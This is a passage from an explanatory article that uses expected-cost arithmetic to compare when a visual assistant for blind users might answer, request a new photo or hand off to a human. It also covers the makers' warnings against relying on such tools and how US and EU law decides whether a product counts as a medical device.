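An assistant could choose between these options by comparing their expected costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, a new photo costs 1 and a human costs 5, including the wait and the loss of privacy. The chance of error is 5% with the current photo and 0.5% after a new one. If the human is always right, the expected costs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{answer now} &= 0.05 \times 100 = 5 \\
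\text{new photo} &= 1 + 0.005 \times 100 = 1.5 \\
\text{human} &= 5
\end{aligned}$$

Taking a new photo is clearly the best choice here. In general, it is better than answering at once if the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the penalty for a wrong answer, is greater than the penalty for taking the photo. With these figures, the chance of error must fall by more than one percentage point.

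The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Answer now | New photo | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| A wrong answer costs 10, as with a soup label | 0.5 | 1.05 | 5 |
| A wrong answer costs 1,000, as with a dangerous dose | 50 | 6 | 5 |
| The new photo lowers the chance of error only to 4.5% | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| The human is wrong 1% of the time | 5 | 1.5 | 6 |

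For the soup, the assistant should just answer. For the dangerous dose, it should call a person, because even a 0.5% chance of error is too high. Taking a new photo is the worst choice if it would hardly help, for example because the label is worn away.

The assistant can also try a new photo first and call a person only if the label is still unreadable. Suppose the new photo makes the label readable 70% of the time, with a 0.5% chance of error, and the assistant calls a person the other 30% of the time. The expected loss is 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.85. That is more than the 1.5 in the original example, which assumed that the new photo always works, but still less than answering or calling a person immediately.

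These calculations need a realistic estimate of the chance of error. If the model estimates 0.1% when the true chance is 5%, the expected penalty for answering at once will come out as 0.1, and the assistant will never ask for another photo. The penalties also vary between people. A new photo is quick for someone who can see the screen, but a blind person with shaky hands may need several attempts, and someone with a confidential letter may set the penalty for showing it to a human far above 5.

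### What the makers advise against

Guided Vision carries a warning that it is not a medical device, and Keverenge reports that users shouldn't rely on it to navigate, detect obstacles or replace a white cane. Aira's trial excluded outdoor navigation, crossing intersections and tasks that require complex judgement. Lai and colleagues intend their research system's concern ratings to help carers decide, not to serve as emergency alerts.

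It is unclear whether medicine labels fall under Guided Vision's advertised uses or its warning, and a written warning does not stop the software from answering when a user asks about a dose. The software could require a barcode, a second photo or a human check before it reads out a dose.

In both the United States and the European Union, whether a product is legally a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so calling it "not a medical device" doesn't settle the question by itself. The US definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the EU definition also names monitoring a disease and compensating for a disability. A camera sold to describe rooms may therefore fall outside the definitions, while similar hardware and software could fall within them if sold to monitor a patient's illness.
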